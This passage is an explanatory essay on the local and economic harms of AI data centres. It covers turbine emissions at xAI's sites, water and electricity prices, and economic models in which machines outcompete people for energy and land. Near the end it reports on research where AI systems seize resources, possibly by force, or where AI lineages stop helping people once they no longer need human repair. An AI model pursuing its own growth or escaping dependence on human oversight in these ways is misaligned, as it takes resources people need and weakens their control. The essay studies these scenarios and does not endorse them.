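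The team tested the satellite method on seven power plants with known emissions and found that it underestimated them, so they multiplied their result by 1.78. But even the uncorrected figure, 489 kg, is more than double the other team's. Gas deliveries to the site suggest emissions of 181 to 309 kg in late summer, which favours the lower estimate, although that calculation relies on exhaust tests of turbines elsewhere. Continuous measurements in the exhaust stacks would settle the question, but they are required only for the permanent plant, not the temporary turbines.

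The lower emissions figure gives an estimate of 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Using a newer study of the link between particles and deaths would raise the estimate to about 8.5 deaths. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher emissions figure would raise it from 4.4 to about 18.

Most of these deaths would occur beyond the turbines' immediate surroundings. Nitrate particles take hours to form, so only half of the modelled deaths fall within about 150 km of the site, and 82% fall outside Mississippi. The estimate leaves out ozone, soot from the turbines, and childhood asthma linked to nitrogen dioxide. Asthma is the harm one would most expect near the site, so people in south Memphis can learn little about their own risk from the figure of 4.4.

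### What the company and its defenders reply

xAI argues that its turbines need no air permits because they are mobile. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality agreed in 2025 and maintains that the turbines comply with state rules. The department let some of them run for five months beyond the usual limit of a year because the permanent turbines are late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The US Justice Department also took the company's side. It calls the turbines a matter of national security because federal agencies rely on AI tools, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* explains.

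No court has yet found that xAI broke the law. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued over the company's Colossus 2 turbines in April 2026, and on 30 October a federal judge ruled that they are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan. When The Vanguard USA published *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), she had not yet decided whether to restrict the turbines while the case continues. A month later, the federal government asked to appeal an earlier ruling that had allowed the case to proceed (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

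None of these arguments concerns how much pollution people breathe. The company's defenders have better evidence on that from its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, which once had 35 turbines and now has permits for 15. A University of Memphis professor modelled the emissions xAI reported there and found no threat to local air if the company's figures are right, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are true*.

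512 Pixels' *‘Memphis Community Against Pollution’ Launching Air Quality Tests* reports that the City of Memphis tested the air and found no dangerous pollution, though critics questioned the method. Satellite data analysed for TIME showed that average nitrogen dioxide rose by only 3% after xAI arrived, but peaks near the site rose by 79%. Both sides can cite these figures, because people with asthma can react to a short peak. In Southaven, by contrast, the fleet is much larger and the average has clearly risen.

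The best defence of on-site power is that most of this pollution is avoidable. Turbines with catalytic controls emit about 0.04 kg of NOx per megawatt-hour, less than a quarter of what the regional grid emits to meet extra demand. Turbines without these controls emit 0.46 kg, more than twice the grid's rate. Over 30 years, the controls on a new turbine would prevent harm worth about one and a half times their cost.

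The rules give the company little reason to install pollution controls. A regulator who considers only the year or two that a turbine spends at one site counts the full cost of the controls but a fraction of their benefit. Counting only Mississippi's share of the harm also makes the controls appear to cost more than they are worth. But the turbines' owner expects them to last 25 years and can lease them to one site after another. Much of the harm therefore comes from what the law lets a company ignore, and standards that applied to each turbine at every site could prevent it.

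### Why a small share of water can be a large one

Water figures are easy to misread because some measure withdrawal and others measure consumption. Withdrawal is the water taken from a river, an aquifer or the public supply. Consumption is the part that does not return, usually because it evaporates. A power plant that pumps in river water for cooling and returns it a few degrees warmer withdraws a great deal but consumes little. A data centre with evaporative cooling withdraws less, but most of that water evaporates.

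AI also uses water, both to cool servers on site and to generate their electricity. The water used for electricity includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) projects that AI servers in the United States will have a combined water footprint averaging 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres a year from 2024 to 2030. The figure for 2030 itself would be higher. About 71% of the water goes to electricity generation and 29% to cooling on site.

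In the study's middle scenario, this comes to about 4.9 litres for each kilowatt-hour, of which 1.4 litres are for cooling on site. At that rate, a data centre that draws 100 MW all year would need about 3,400 cubic metres of cooling water a day. In a town of 20,000 people who each use 300 litres a day at home, or 6,000 cubic metres in total, it would add 57% to household demand. That amount would be negligible in a national total, but the town has only one set of wells, pipes and treatment works to supply it. These are under the most strain on hot, dry days, when gardens need watering and evaporative coolers use the most water.

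The town is invented, and a real data centre could use much more water or much less. The researchers calculate that the best cooling practices would cut on-site water use by 86% and the worst would raise it by 88%. Location matters even more, since the best choice of sites would halve the total water footprint and the worst would more than quadruple it. Sites with low-carbon electricity can still have a large water footprint, because hydropower loses a lot of water to evaporation. The national projection shows where shortages are possible, but finding out whether a data centre has left a particular town short of water takes local meter readings and checks on the town's wells.

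Dry cooling can remove most of a data centre's on-site demand for water, but it uses more electricity than wet cooling. Evaporating a litre of water carries away about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so wet cooling needs little electricity. Air absorbs much less heat, and on a hot day it is not much cooler than the pipes. The fans then use more power and the operator may need to run chillers, at a time when air conditioning is already straining the grid.

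The extra electricity takes water to generate, but on the study's averages a dry-cooled site would need about 40% more power before it used more water overall. Dry cooling usually needs much less extra power than that, so it usually saves water. The town gains most, because the remaining water use happens at distant power plants. In mild weather, an operator may not have to use more energy to save water. The best practices in Xiao and colleagues' model, which include cooling with outside air whenever it is cold enough, also cut total energy use by almost 7%.

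Operators also point to water recycling. xAI said it was spending $80 million on a water recycling plant in Memphis, according to Fortune (2025). Such a plant could help, because treated wastewater can replace drinking water in cooling systems. But people in Memphis could judge how much drinking water it saves only from the utility's records once the plant is running.

### Land, heat and noise

How much a community loses when a data centre takes over land depends on what was there before. xAI put its first Memphis site in an industrial park near factories and a gas plant, where it displaced little. The same buildings on farmland or beside a housing estate would take away more. Construction also brings lorries and dust, but it appears to add little nitrogen dioxide. Qiang and colleagues found no detectable rise in the gas at Southaven before the turbines came, or at a large campus under construction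 in Louisiana.

Data centres also release their servers' heat into the neighbourhood. If the heat from a site drawing 1 GW spread evenly over a square 10 km on each side, it would add 10 watts per square metre, about a twentieth of the average sunlight reaching the ground. Turbines beside the site add more heat, because a large part of their fuel's energy leaves in the exhaust. The neighbourhood may not become noticeably warmer, because hot air rises and wind carries it away. Measuring the effect on people living there would require temperature readings upwind and downwind of the site, before and after it opens.

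Noise is the harm that people in Southaven notice most directly. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes a constant drone, like an aeroplane that takes off but never leaves, that gets into nearby homes despite a $7 million sound wall. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the turbines, has children aged 12 or under who say it keeps them awake. Such accounts are good evidence that the noise disturbs people, but sound readings inside their homes would be needed to compare it with a busy road or estimate its effect on their health. Logsdon doesn't think her family could afford to move. She bought her house for $79,000 about 11 years ago, and her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper.

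## The case that supply, prices and efficiency will limit the harm

AI uses about half a percent of the world's electricity, but that small global share doesn't help people in Southaven who have trouble sleeping. Hannah Ritchie, who calculated the figure for the statistics website Our World in Data, agrees that the problems are local. She thinks the main question is whether particular grids can meet the surge in demand while keeping prices and emissions under control. Some economists are more optimistic. They have found that electricity prices tended to fall in American states where demand grew, and they think new supply and better rules can limit the harm elsewhere.

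### How small AI's share is

In Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), Ritchie calculates that AI-focused data centres use about 0.5% of the world's electricity. She divides the IEA's estimate of their use in 2025, 155 TWh, by the 31,800 TWh that the world generated. The 155 TWh is about a third of what all data centres used. AI's share of all energy is smaller, between 0.1% and 0.2%, because electricity makes up only about a fifth of the energy people use.

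One person's chatbot use is also a small part of their footprint. Google estimates that a typical text query to its Gemini model takes 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a television uses in ten seconds. One minute under an electric shower takes 160 watt-hours, enough for more than 600 such queries. Electricity use in the European Union, including by factories and offices, averages about 17,000 watt-hours per person per day.

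But heavier uses can take much more energy. The IEA estimates that an AI agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) uses around 50 watt-hours on a task that requires long reasoning. Someone who gave an agent 100 of these tasks a day would use 5,000 watt-hours, or 29% of the European average. Few people do that today, but a business that runs agents continuously easily could.

AI's water use looks modest on a national scale too. Xiao and colleagues' highest projection for AI servers in the United States averaged 1.125 billion cubic metres a year. If 340 million Americans each use 300 litres a day at home, they use about 37 billion cubic metres a year, so the servers would need about 3% of that amount. Farms and power plants withdraw far more water than homes do.

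Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some places. Ritchie points out that they use 5% in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia. Their total use worldwide is also uncertain. S&P Global, a data company, puts it at 788 TWh for 2025, while the IEA puts it at 485 TWh. Cryptocurrency mining explains at most about two-thirds of the gap.

### How more demand can lower rates

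The earlier wholesale example, in which a data centre doubled everyone's price, leaves out a large part of a household's bill. Customers also pay for poles, wires and power plants that cost the same however much electricity flows through them.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour must contribute 6 cents to the fixed costs. If a new data centre buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year and the grid has room for it, the contribution falls to 5 cents for everyone. But if the utility has to spend an extra $200 million a year on lines and plants, the contribution rises to about 6.7 cents. The break-even point for extra spending is $120 million a year, which is what the data centre pays towards fixed costs at the old rate. ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates* gives the general rule that other customers'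 rates tend to fall if a new customer brings in more revenue than it costs to serve, and to rise if it brings in less.

The best-known evidence that rates have fallen comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O’Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) compares inflation-adjusted price changes in 48 states between 2019 and 2024. It uses regression, a statistical method, to separate the effects of factors that vary together, including growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, state renewable-energy requirements, gas prices and major power cuts. The regression has a separate term for California because wildfire costs had raised prices there so much.

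Growth of 10% in electricity sales was associated with a price reduction of 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a standard error of 0.1 cents. A home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save $60 if it received the full reduction. Utilities had been spending heavily to replace and refurbish old wires, and Wiser and colleagues think growing demand reduced prices by spreading this fixed cost over more sales.

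Households may not have received the full reduction. When the researchers looked at residential prices alone, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They note that businesses led the growth in demand, and that the rules for dividing costs have tended to favour large customers. The study optimists cite most often therefore gives some support to Peskoe's complaint about who pays.

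The study also measures growth in all electricity demand, not just data centres', and it can't rule out that large customers chose states where prices were going to stay low anyway. EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies fund, tried to solve this problem by looking for something that influenced where companies built data centres but had no other link to recent electricity prices. It chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state, because companies later laid much of the country's fibre-optic cable along these highways and data centres need fast cable.

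EPRI estimates that, between 2015 and 2024, doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential electricity prices by 3.5%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by about 160% from 2019 to 2024, which implies a price reduction of roughly 6%. EPRI found no sign that utilities had shifted costs onto households.

The result depends on the assumption that the highway plan affected prices only through data centres. Highways also attracted people, warehouses and factories. EPRI adjusts for population and economic activity, but if the adjustment is incomplete, its estimate of the savings from data centres will include savings that other customers brought. Comparisons between states can also miss a cost that every state in a shared market pays. EPRI looked for effects on neighbouring states and found none, but its data end before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers.

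### Why prices can fall in one place and rise in another

Long Lam and Natalie Northrup of the Brattle Group, a consultancy, modelled a 500 MW customer joining a 3,000 MW utility system under dozens of conditions. According to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*, adding the customer cut other people's rates by about 6% in the best case and raised them by about 9% in the worst. The result depended mostly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the customer used as much power as it had promised, and what the utility charged it.

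This range largely reconciles the Berkeley finding with the higher costs in PJM. Many American grids had spare capacity in the years up to 2024, after decades in which demand barely grew. PJM ran short of capacity afterwards. Wiser and colleagues cite PJM's auctions as proof that a surge in demand can raise retail prices sharply, and they leave open how long the increase will last. In the title of a June 2026 commentary for the R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Friday*, Michael Giberson similarly writes that growing electricity use lowers rates only up to a point.

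Statewide averages can also hide local increases. A University of Southern California study, which the National Center for Energy Analytics summarises, looked at points on the grid where wholesale prices are set. When the first data centre opened at one of these points, crowded power lines added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the local price over the next year. The Cornell researchers likewise found the largest wholesale increases on grids that were already stretched.

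Rana, Kaps and Netessine found that data centres raised household prices less where utilities were already using their infrastructure heavily, according to Market Business News. This is the opposite of what we would expect if only spare capacity mattered. These utilities may plan better or write tougher contracts, since the increase was also smaller where utilities had experience with large industrial customers. The researchers found a clear price increase only from data centres that rent space to other firms, not from the biggest technology companies' own centres.

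Studies disagree on whether data centers raise or lower residential power rates nationally. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports on a working paper that contradicts EPRI. At the July 2026 average price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 2.1% increase would cost the same home about $38 a year. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review of earlier studies, found no evidence of systematic cost-shifting but warned that the risk remains.

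Some utilities now promise lower rates. According to Life:Powered's advocacy newsletter *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, Alabama Power has applied to cut its rates by $160 million in 2027, mainly because it expects more revenue from data centres. That is an average of $100 per customer across 1.6 million homes and businesses. The saving depends on the data centres opening on time and paying as much as the company expects.

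### Efficiency and the rebound effect

According to Fortune (2026), the investor Mark Cuban accepts that people will use AI more, but thinks it will become so efficient that companies won't need all the data centre capacity they are building. He expects many data centres to end up as pickleball courts. The energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Whether total energy consumption also falls depends on the *rebound effect*, the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper.

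Suppose a company runs a million AI tasks a day at 1 watt-hour each, or 1 megawatt-hour in total. Better chips and software then cut the energy per task to 0.1 watt-hours, and the company lowers its price in proportion. If customers now run 5 million tasks a day, the company uses half as much energy as before. At 10 million tasks, it uses the same amount as before. At 15 million, it uses 1.5 megawatt-hours, 50% more than before the improvements.

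Elasticity measures how strongly people respond to a price. If the cost of a task falls by a factor of k and the elasticity is ε, total energy use changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). With a tenfold fall in cost, an elasticity of 0.5 cuts energy use by about two-thirds, while an elasticity of 1.2 raises it by nearly 60%. Cuban's prediction therefore holds only if the elasticity is below 1 or people eventually have all the AI they want.

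Recent growth in AI use appears to have outpaced efficiency gains. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, although each task needed perhaps a tenth as much energy as before. If both figures describe the same mix of work, the amount of work must have grown about fifteenfold. The IEA says model providers reported three times as many active users over the past year, so the work per user would have grown about fivefold. Not all of this growth is rebound, because the models also improved and people would have used better models more even at the old price.

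People also move on to tasks that use more electricity. An agent task that uses 50 watt-hours needs as much electricity as about 200 text queries. If efficiency improved another tenfold, the task would use 5 watt-hours, still about 20 times as much as a text query uses today. A person can read only so many answers in a day, but agents can work unattended, so human attention sets no firm limit on how much electricity they use.

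Efficiency helps, because the same work would have needed far more power on older systems. But while grid connections are scarce, a company with a 100 MW connection has a strong incentive to keep using all 100 MW and sell more computing. The load on the local grid would not fall until customers stopped buying the extra computing.

### Making room on the grid

A grid must be large enough for its busiest hours, so much of its capacity is unused the rest of the time. Suppose a region's power plants can supply 100 GW, and demand without data centres exceeds 95 GW for only 50 hours a year. Data centres that need 5 GW could run at full power for the rest of the year without any new plants. Shutting down for those 50 hours would reduce their running time by 0.6%.

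Data centre operators can reduce their use of grid power without shutting down completely by pausing the training of a model, sending work to another region or drawing on batteries. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. It suggests that grid operators offer faster connections to companies that agree to use less power at critical times. The Brattle Group's *The Untapped Grid* (2026) estimates that better use of existing capacity could cut electricity rates for all customers by 3.4% from current levels, or 4.8% compared with growth under present practice. According to Latitude Media, the methods it considers include home batteries and smart thermostats as well as flexible data centres.

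A company loses revenue when its expensive AI chips sit idle, so it may agree to operate flexibly only if that gets its data centre connected sooner. It may also meet its promise by switching on diesel generators or gas turbines, which relieves the grid but exposes neighbours to more exhaust. In the Texas modelling described earlier, flexible operation recovered only a small part of the added cost.

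The growth that companies plan will also require new power plants. High prices should attract them, and EPRI's researchers argue that new plants are often cheaper than the older ones they displace, but warn that this depends on affordable turbines and transformers and on timely permits. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, which has lengthened the wait for them. In PJM, the price ceiling protects customers from the highest bills but also reduces the incentive to build. Tech Xplore's *Data centers are driving up power bills* (2026) reports a projection that data centres and cryptocurrency mining will raise American power costs by 6% to 29% on average by 2030, and by up to 57% in some places.

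Building too much is also a risk. According to Life:Powered, companies have asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, about five times its record peak demand, but only about 3.4 GW of data centres operate there. To keep other customers from paying for unused equipment, regulators can require data centres to pay a minimum amount even if they use less power than they reserved, and to provide collateral before construction begins. These rules protect households only if the minimum payments cover most of the equipment's cost and continue for nearly as long as the equipment lasts.

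### What AI might save elsewhere

AI could also reduce the energy that other industries use. It can help factories adjust their furnaces and help grid operators carry more power on existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

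The effect on emissions depends on the fuel saved. Burning natural gas releases about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per exajoule, so if all the savings came from gas, they would avoid about 730 million tonnes. That is about twice the 350 million tonnes that the IEA projects for data centres in 2035, so industry would have to achieve nearly half of the potential savings to offset those emissions. Saving coal would avoid more emissions, and saving clean electricity would avoid much less.

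The IEA describes the 13 exajoules as a potential that depends on removing the barriers to adoption. Energy companies told the agency that their main obstacle is a lack of digital skills. Much equipment has no digital connection, and data are often fragmented or confidential. Policies that promote AI for this purpose cover less than half of the world's energy demand.

Rebound can occur here too, because a factory with lower energy costs can sell more goods. The IEA calculates that AI could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points. It also calculates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, and a rise at the top of that range would cancel the whole 3% saving. Many of the savings may also need only small, specialised models, which would make them a weak argument for building the largest data centres.

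### What would have to stay true for decades

AI's share of electricity use is small partly because the industry is young. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption in the five years to 2030. If they kept tripling it every five years, they would pass the world's present electricity generation around 2049. No source cited here forecasts that, and shortages of chips, money or customers could end the growth much sooner. But AI's small share today is a reason to expect limited harm only if growth slows, or if supply keeps up without taking what people need. Some companies hope to get that extra electricity in orbit.

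Prices must also include the external costs of turbine exhaust and new power lines. Otherwise competition rewards the company that leaves the most costs to others. Higher prices will attract new supply either way, but not necessarily the least harmful kind.

Finally, people need enough income to buy what the market supplies. High prices encourage companies to build power plants, but until those plants open, people who can't afford electricity go without it. Most households in rich countries can get through a few years of high prices, and governments can help those who can't. That would be much harder if machines replaced most paid work and the demand for electricity came mainly from the machines' owners.

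## The case that machine industry could outbid people for resources

If the owners of machines kept paying more for energy and land than other people could afford, those people could lose access to food, heating and light, even if no one broke a law or wished them harm. The evidence for this danger comes mostly from economic models of a future in which machines do most of the work.

Suppose a region has a fixed supply of electricity, and everything a person needs in a day takes 20 kilowatt-hours to produce. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, those necessities cost $2. Companies then install machines that earn $2 from each kilowatt-hour, and their competition for power pushes the price towards $2. At that price, the same necessities cost $40. A woman with $30 a day can now buy only three-quarters of what she needs. Her neighbour owns solar panels that produce 50 kilowatt-hours a day. His daily income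 from them rises from $5 to $100, so he can pay for his necessities and have $60 left.

To survive in such a market, a person needs enough income from work and assets to pay for necessities. If w is her daily wage, E the energy she owns, n the energy she needs and p the price, the condition is w + pE ≥ pn. With a wage of $30 and no energy of her own, the woman can afford her necessities until the price reaches $1.50. If she owned 5 kilowatt-hours a day, she could afford them up to a price of $2. If she owned all 20 kilowatt-hours she needs, she could afford them at any price, because her income would rise as fast as her costs. High prices are therefore most dangerous to people who own little and live on their wages.

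Markets have sent local resources to richer buyers far away before, on a smaller scale. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, gives two examples. Agribusiness takes most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

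### Why wages could fall

Machines have mostly raised wages so far. A computer that does one task well makes the remaining tasks more valuable, so an accountant with a spreadsheet can earn more than one without. But a computer that can do the accountant's whole job competes with her.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how machines could first raise wages and then lower them. Output is Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. While these machines cost too much to be worth building, wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth building, investors add more until paying for a machine worker brings the same return as buying an ordinary computer. Wages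 then fall as fast as the price of computers.

Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. A wage of $40,000 would then fall to $20,000 in two years and to $1,250 in ten, while the economy would grow by 45% a year instead of 4.3%. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on if a machine costs less than that to run. AI prices may fall even faster than Hanson assumes, since Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

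The model depends on machines replacing people almost everywhere. If customers still want people to provide some services, perhaps for status, wages can rise with output again. In Hanson's example with a few such jobs, the economy still doubles every 27 months. Hanson also cites his own projection from past growth that an era of such rapid doubling would start around 2025, with large uncertainty. World output still grows by only a few per cent a year.

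In Epoch AI's essay *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett considers a growing population of machines working with a fixed supply of land. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He adds land, W, to the production formula, so that output is Y = A L^a K^b W^c, where A is productivity, L is labor, K is capital, and a + b + c = 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is aY/L.

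Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AGI increases the supply of labour a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%, because a thousand times as many workers share the same factories and tools. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage only halves. Technology that doubled output from the same inputs would then return the wage to its original level.

Barnett thinks technology may offset the shortage of land for many years after AGI arrives, and that wages could even rise. He doesn't expect this to last forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, nothing offsets that shortage, and each additional machine lowers the wage.

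In farming economies before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, people starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Economists call this pattern Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus. With AGI, wages could stay below human subsistence, because machines could keep working for a wage that covered only their energy. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below that level at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. These odds are his guesses, not results of the formula, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer human workers.

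### Why land and energy could cost more

Rising land rents make the fall in wages much worse for workers. When labour and capital both grow a thousandfold in the example above, the wage halves, while output and the rent on each hectare grow about 500-fold. A worker can then rent only a thousandth as much land as before.

General technological progress doesn't improve this ratio, because it raises wages and rents equally. A worker's access to food would depend on how much land each meal needed. Indoor farms might help, but they need electricity, which machines would also compete for. However, energy isn't in fixed supply today, because companies can still build power plants. Barnett himself thinks the ultimate limits are far away.

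Automation can also raise land prices when machines use no land at all. If machine-made goods become cheap, people may have more money left to bid for houses in good locations. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, finds that this happens only under certain conditions. The model contains a machine-made good, a fixed supply of something like land, and a basic resource that people can use directly or turn into the machine-made good. Total rent on the fixed supply is

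pS = (β/γ)(M − qX).

Here M is the total amount of the basic resource, qX is the amount that goes into the machine-made good, and β/γ is how much people value land relative to using the basic resource directly.

Suppose M is $100, people value land and the basic resource equally, and they spend $40 on machine-made goods. Land rent is then $60. Rent rises to $80 if spending on machine-made goods falls to $20, and drops to $30 if that spending grows to $70. When machine-made goods become cheaper, land rent therefore rises only if people spend less on them in total, which depends on the rebound effect.

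Song's model is a useful counterexample to the claim that automation must make land and resources expensive, but its machines need no land or scarce energy. Real data centres use both, so a large rebound in demand for AI would directly raise land and energy prices. The proofs also call for caution because Song used AI tools extensively in the derivations and says a human must still check them. But the rent formula is simple enough to confirm by adding up what everyone spends.

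### Income from owning things

Low wages need not make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will probably make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because people have other income, such as returns on investments. All three have a commercial interest in this conclusion because the essay comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. In Hanson's model, too, people's average income can grow very quickly if they keep a constant share of the world's capital.

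The average could hide a lot of hardship, though. A Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They expect a growing share of income to go to the owners of computers and robots. Someone with no shares and no earnings from work would fail the survival condition however rich the country became, unless other people or the government supported them.

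*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) extends the argument about ownership by treating people and machines as two populations. People need food and housing, and machines need electricity and spare parts. Each population grows if it receives more than what it needs to maintain itself and shrinks if it receives less. A machine that uses resources to maintain, improve or copy itself competes for them whether or not it is conscious.

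In the simplest version of Korinek's model, people and machines do the same kind of work, and output is Y = T^α (aH + bM)^(1−α), where H and M are the numbers of people and machines, a and b are their productivity, and T is a fixed resource such as land. If the economy already has as many people as it can support, another machine adds more than its upkeep only if its output per unit of upkeep, multiplied by (1−α), exceeds a person's output per unit of upkeep. If α is 0.2, the machine must produce more than 1.25 times as much per unit of upkeep as a person. A machine below that threshold uses more than it adds, which leaves fewer resources for people.

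Above that threshold, more people can live with machines than without them, if people own all the land and the machines receive only their upkeep. Wages would support few of these people. If a machine is four times as efficient as a person, competition drives a person's wage down to a quarter of what that person needs to live, and rent from land must cover the rest. The same machines could therefore support a larger human population or replace it, depending on who receives the rent.

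Korinek then supposes that machines keep getting more productive. In that case, the value of human work and the number of people both shrink towards zero, with three exceptions. People can survive if they keep control of everything and machines never acquire property, if machines have no use for the land and other fixed resources that human goods require, or if machines need something that only people can make.

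Machines that could do every kind of work would not need human labor, but they would need energy, as people do. In the model, people's best protection would therefore be ownership. The Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports Korinek's view that, without corrective action, life will become unlivable for the vast majority of people.

Industry could keep running without human customers, and Korinek calls the common objection that it will always need them a fallacy. A mine can sell metal to a robot factory, which sells robots to a power company, which sells electricity to the mine. This trade can continue without any household buying anything. In a second presentation, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he suggests that machines could gain resources by force, or lawfully by being more productive or saving more patiently. He also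 sees large technology corporations as early examples of such agents, because they absorb huge amounts of resources to improve themselves and their shareholders have little control.

### The reply from comparative advantage

Smith's essay gives the best-known reason to think people could still earn a good living. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every job, but he argues from comparative advantage, which is the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would.

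In Smith's example, one unit of computing power can produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering or $1,000 worth of medical appointments in an hour. A human doctor produces $200 worth of appointments in an hour. The AI is five times as productive as the doctor at medicine, but using it there gives up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. If the doctor has no better use for her time, the economy produces the most, $2,200 an hour, when she sees the patients and the AI does the engineering.

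The doctor keeps her job because computing power is limited. Cheaper AI wouldn't necessarily change this, because a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do. Smith thinks people might then pay far more than they do today for a haircut or a doctor's appointment.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the doctor can afford necessities. Suppose each unit of computing power uses 10 kilowatt-hours an hour. While chips are scarce, an AI company has little use for an extra kilowatt-hour because it has no spare chip to run. Electricity can therefore stay cheap, and most of the $2,000 goes to whoever owns the chips.

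If chips become plentiful, electricity becomes the bottleneck. An AI company could pay up to $200 per kilowatt-hour before losing money on its engineering. At that price, the doctor's 20 kilowatt-hours a day would cost $4,000, and she would earn $1,600 for eight hours of work. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she couldn't afford to live. The price might never get that high, because more AI engineering would lower the value of each hour of it. But the theory of comparative advantage doesn't rule out a price higher than she can pay. Korinek also explains in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI* that the theory predicts gains from trade, but not that the terms will be good enough to live on.

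Smith agrees that the argument fails when people and machines draw on the same scarce input. In the introduction to his repost, he writes that the economic danger is that AI could take so much land and energy that people have too little left. He calls for some limit on data centres. He and Barnett therefore disagree mainly about which resource will run short. Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, which suggests that chips could remain scarce for reasons unrelated to energy. He also expects governments to step in before people starve.

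### Whether competition could favour helpful AI

Korinek's machines use their resources only on themselves. Real AI systems might use some of theirs to help people, if that helped the systems spread. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this as natural selection among AI copies, each with a fixed amount of computing power. Copies with the same training and behaviour form a lineage. In each cycle of training and use, a lineage uses the resources it earns to make more copies. A copy can use all its resources for growth, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed behaviour, or give up a fraction c of them to provide a service to people.

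Helping humanity in general gives an AI lineage no advantage over its rivals, because a healthier or richer human population benefits them all. People have to reward the helpful copies specifically. If the rewards in normal times make up for what copies give up by helping, selection favours lineages whose copies always help.

Help can also spread without such rewards, because it works as insurance. Copies in a lineage share software and equipment, so one failure can disable all of them. If people restore the helpful copies first, a lineage that sometimes helps recovers better than one that never does. When people offer only repairs, selection favours helping with this share of activity:

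f = p/c − (1−p)(1−s)/r − (1−p)(h_A/h_H)/r, where r = 2s − 1.

The chance of a shared failure in each cycle is p, and the probability that people correctly judge whether a copy has helped is s. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the lineage's ability to repair itself with people's ability to repair it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero.

Suppose shared failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources. If people never make mistakes and the lineage can't repair itself, selection favours copies that spend 20% of their activity on help. If people judge correctly 95% of the time, that share falls to about 15%. If the lineage can also do a tenth as much repair as people can, the share falls below 4%. Selection stops favouring any help once the lineage can do about 13% as much repair as people can.

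Human support may also weaken over time. As the AI population grows, people may not have enough capacity to repair all the systems adequately. People also have reason to leave the work of finding out which systems are helpful to others, since everyone benefits from it no matter who does it.

Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may be too little to save people. In Lo and Zhao's model, the human population grows at its normal rate, plus the benefit from helpful AI activity, minus the harm from self-directed AI activity. Both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the benefit and the harm are equally strong and can grow without limit, more than half of AI activity must be helpful for people to survive. With only the 20% in the best case above, people would die out despite the help, provided that the AI population could outgrow the human one without human repairs.

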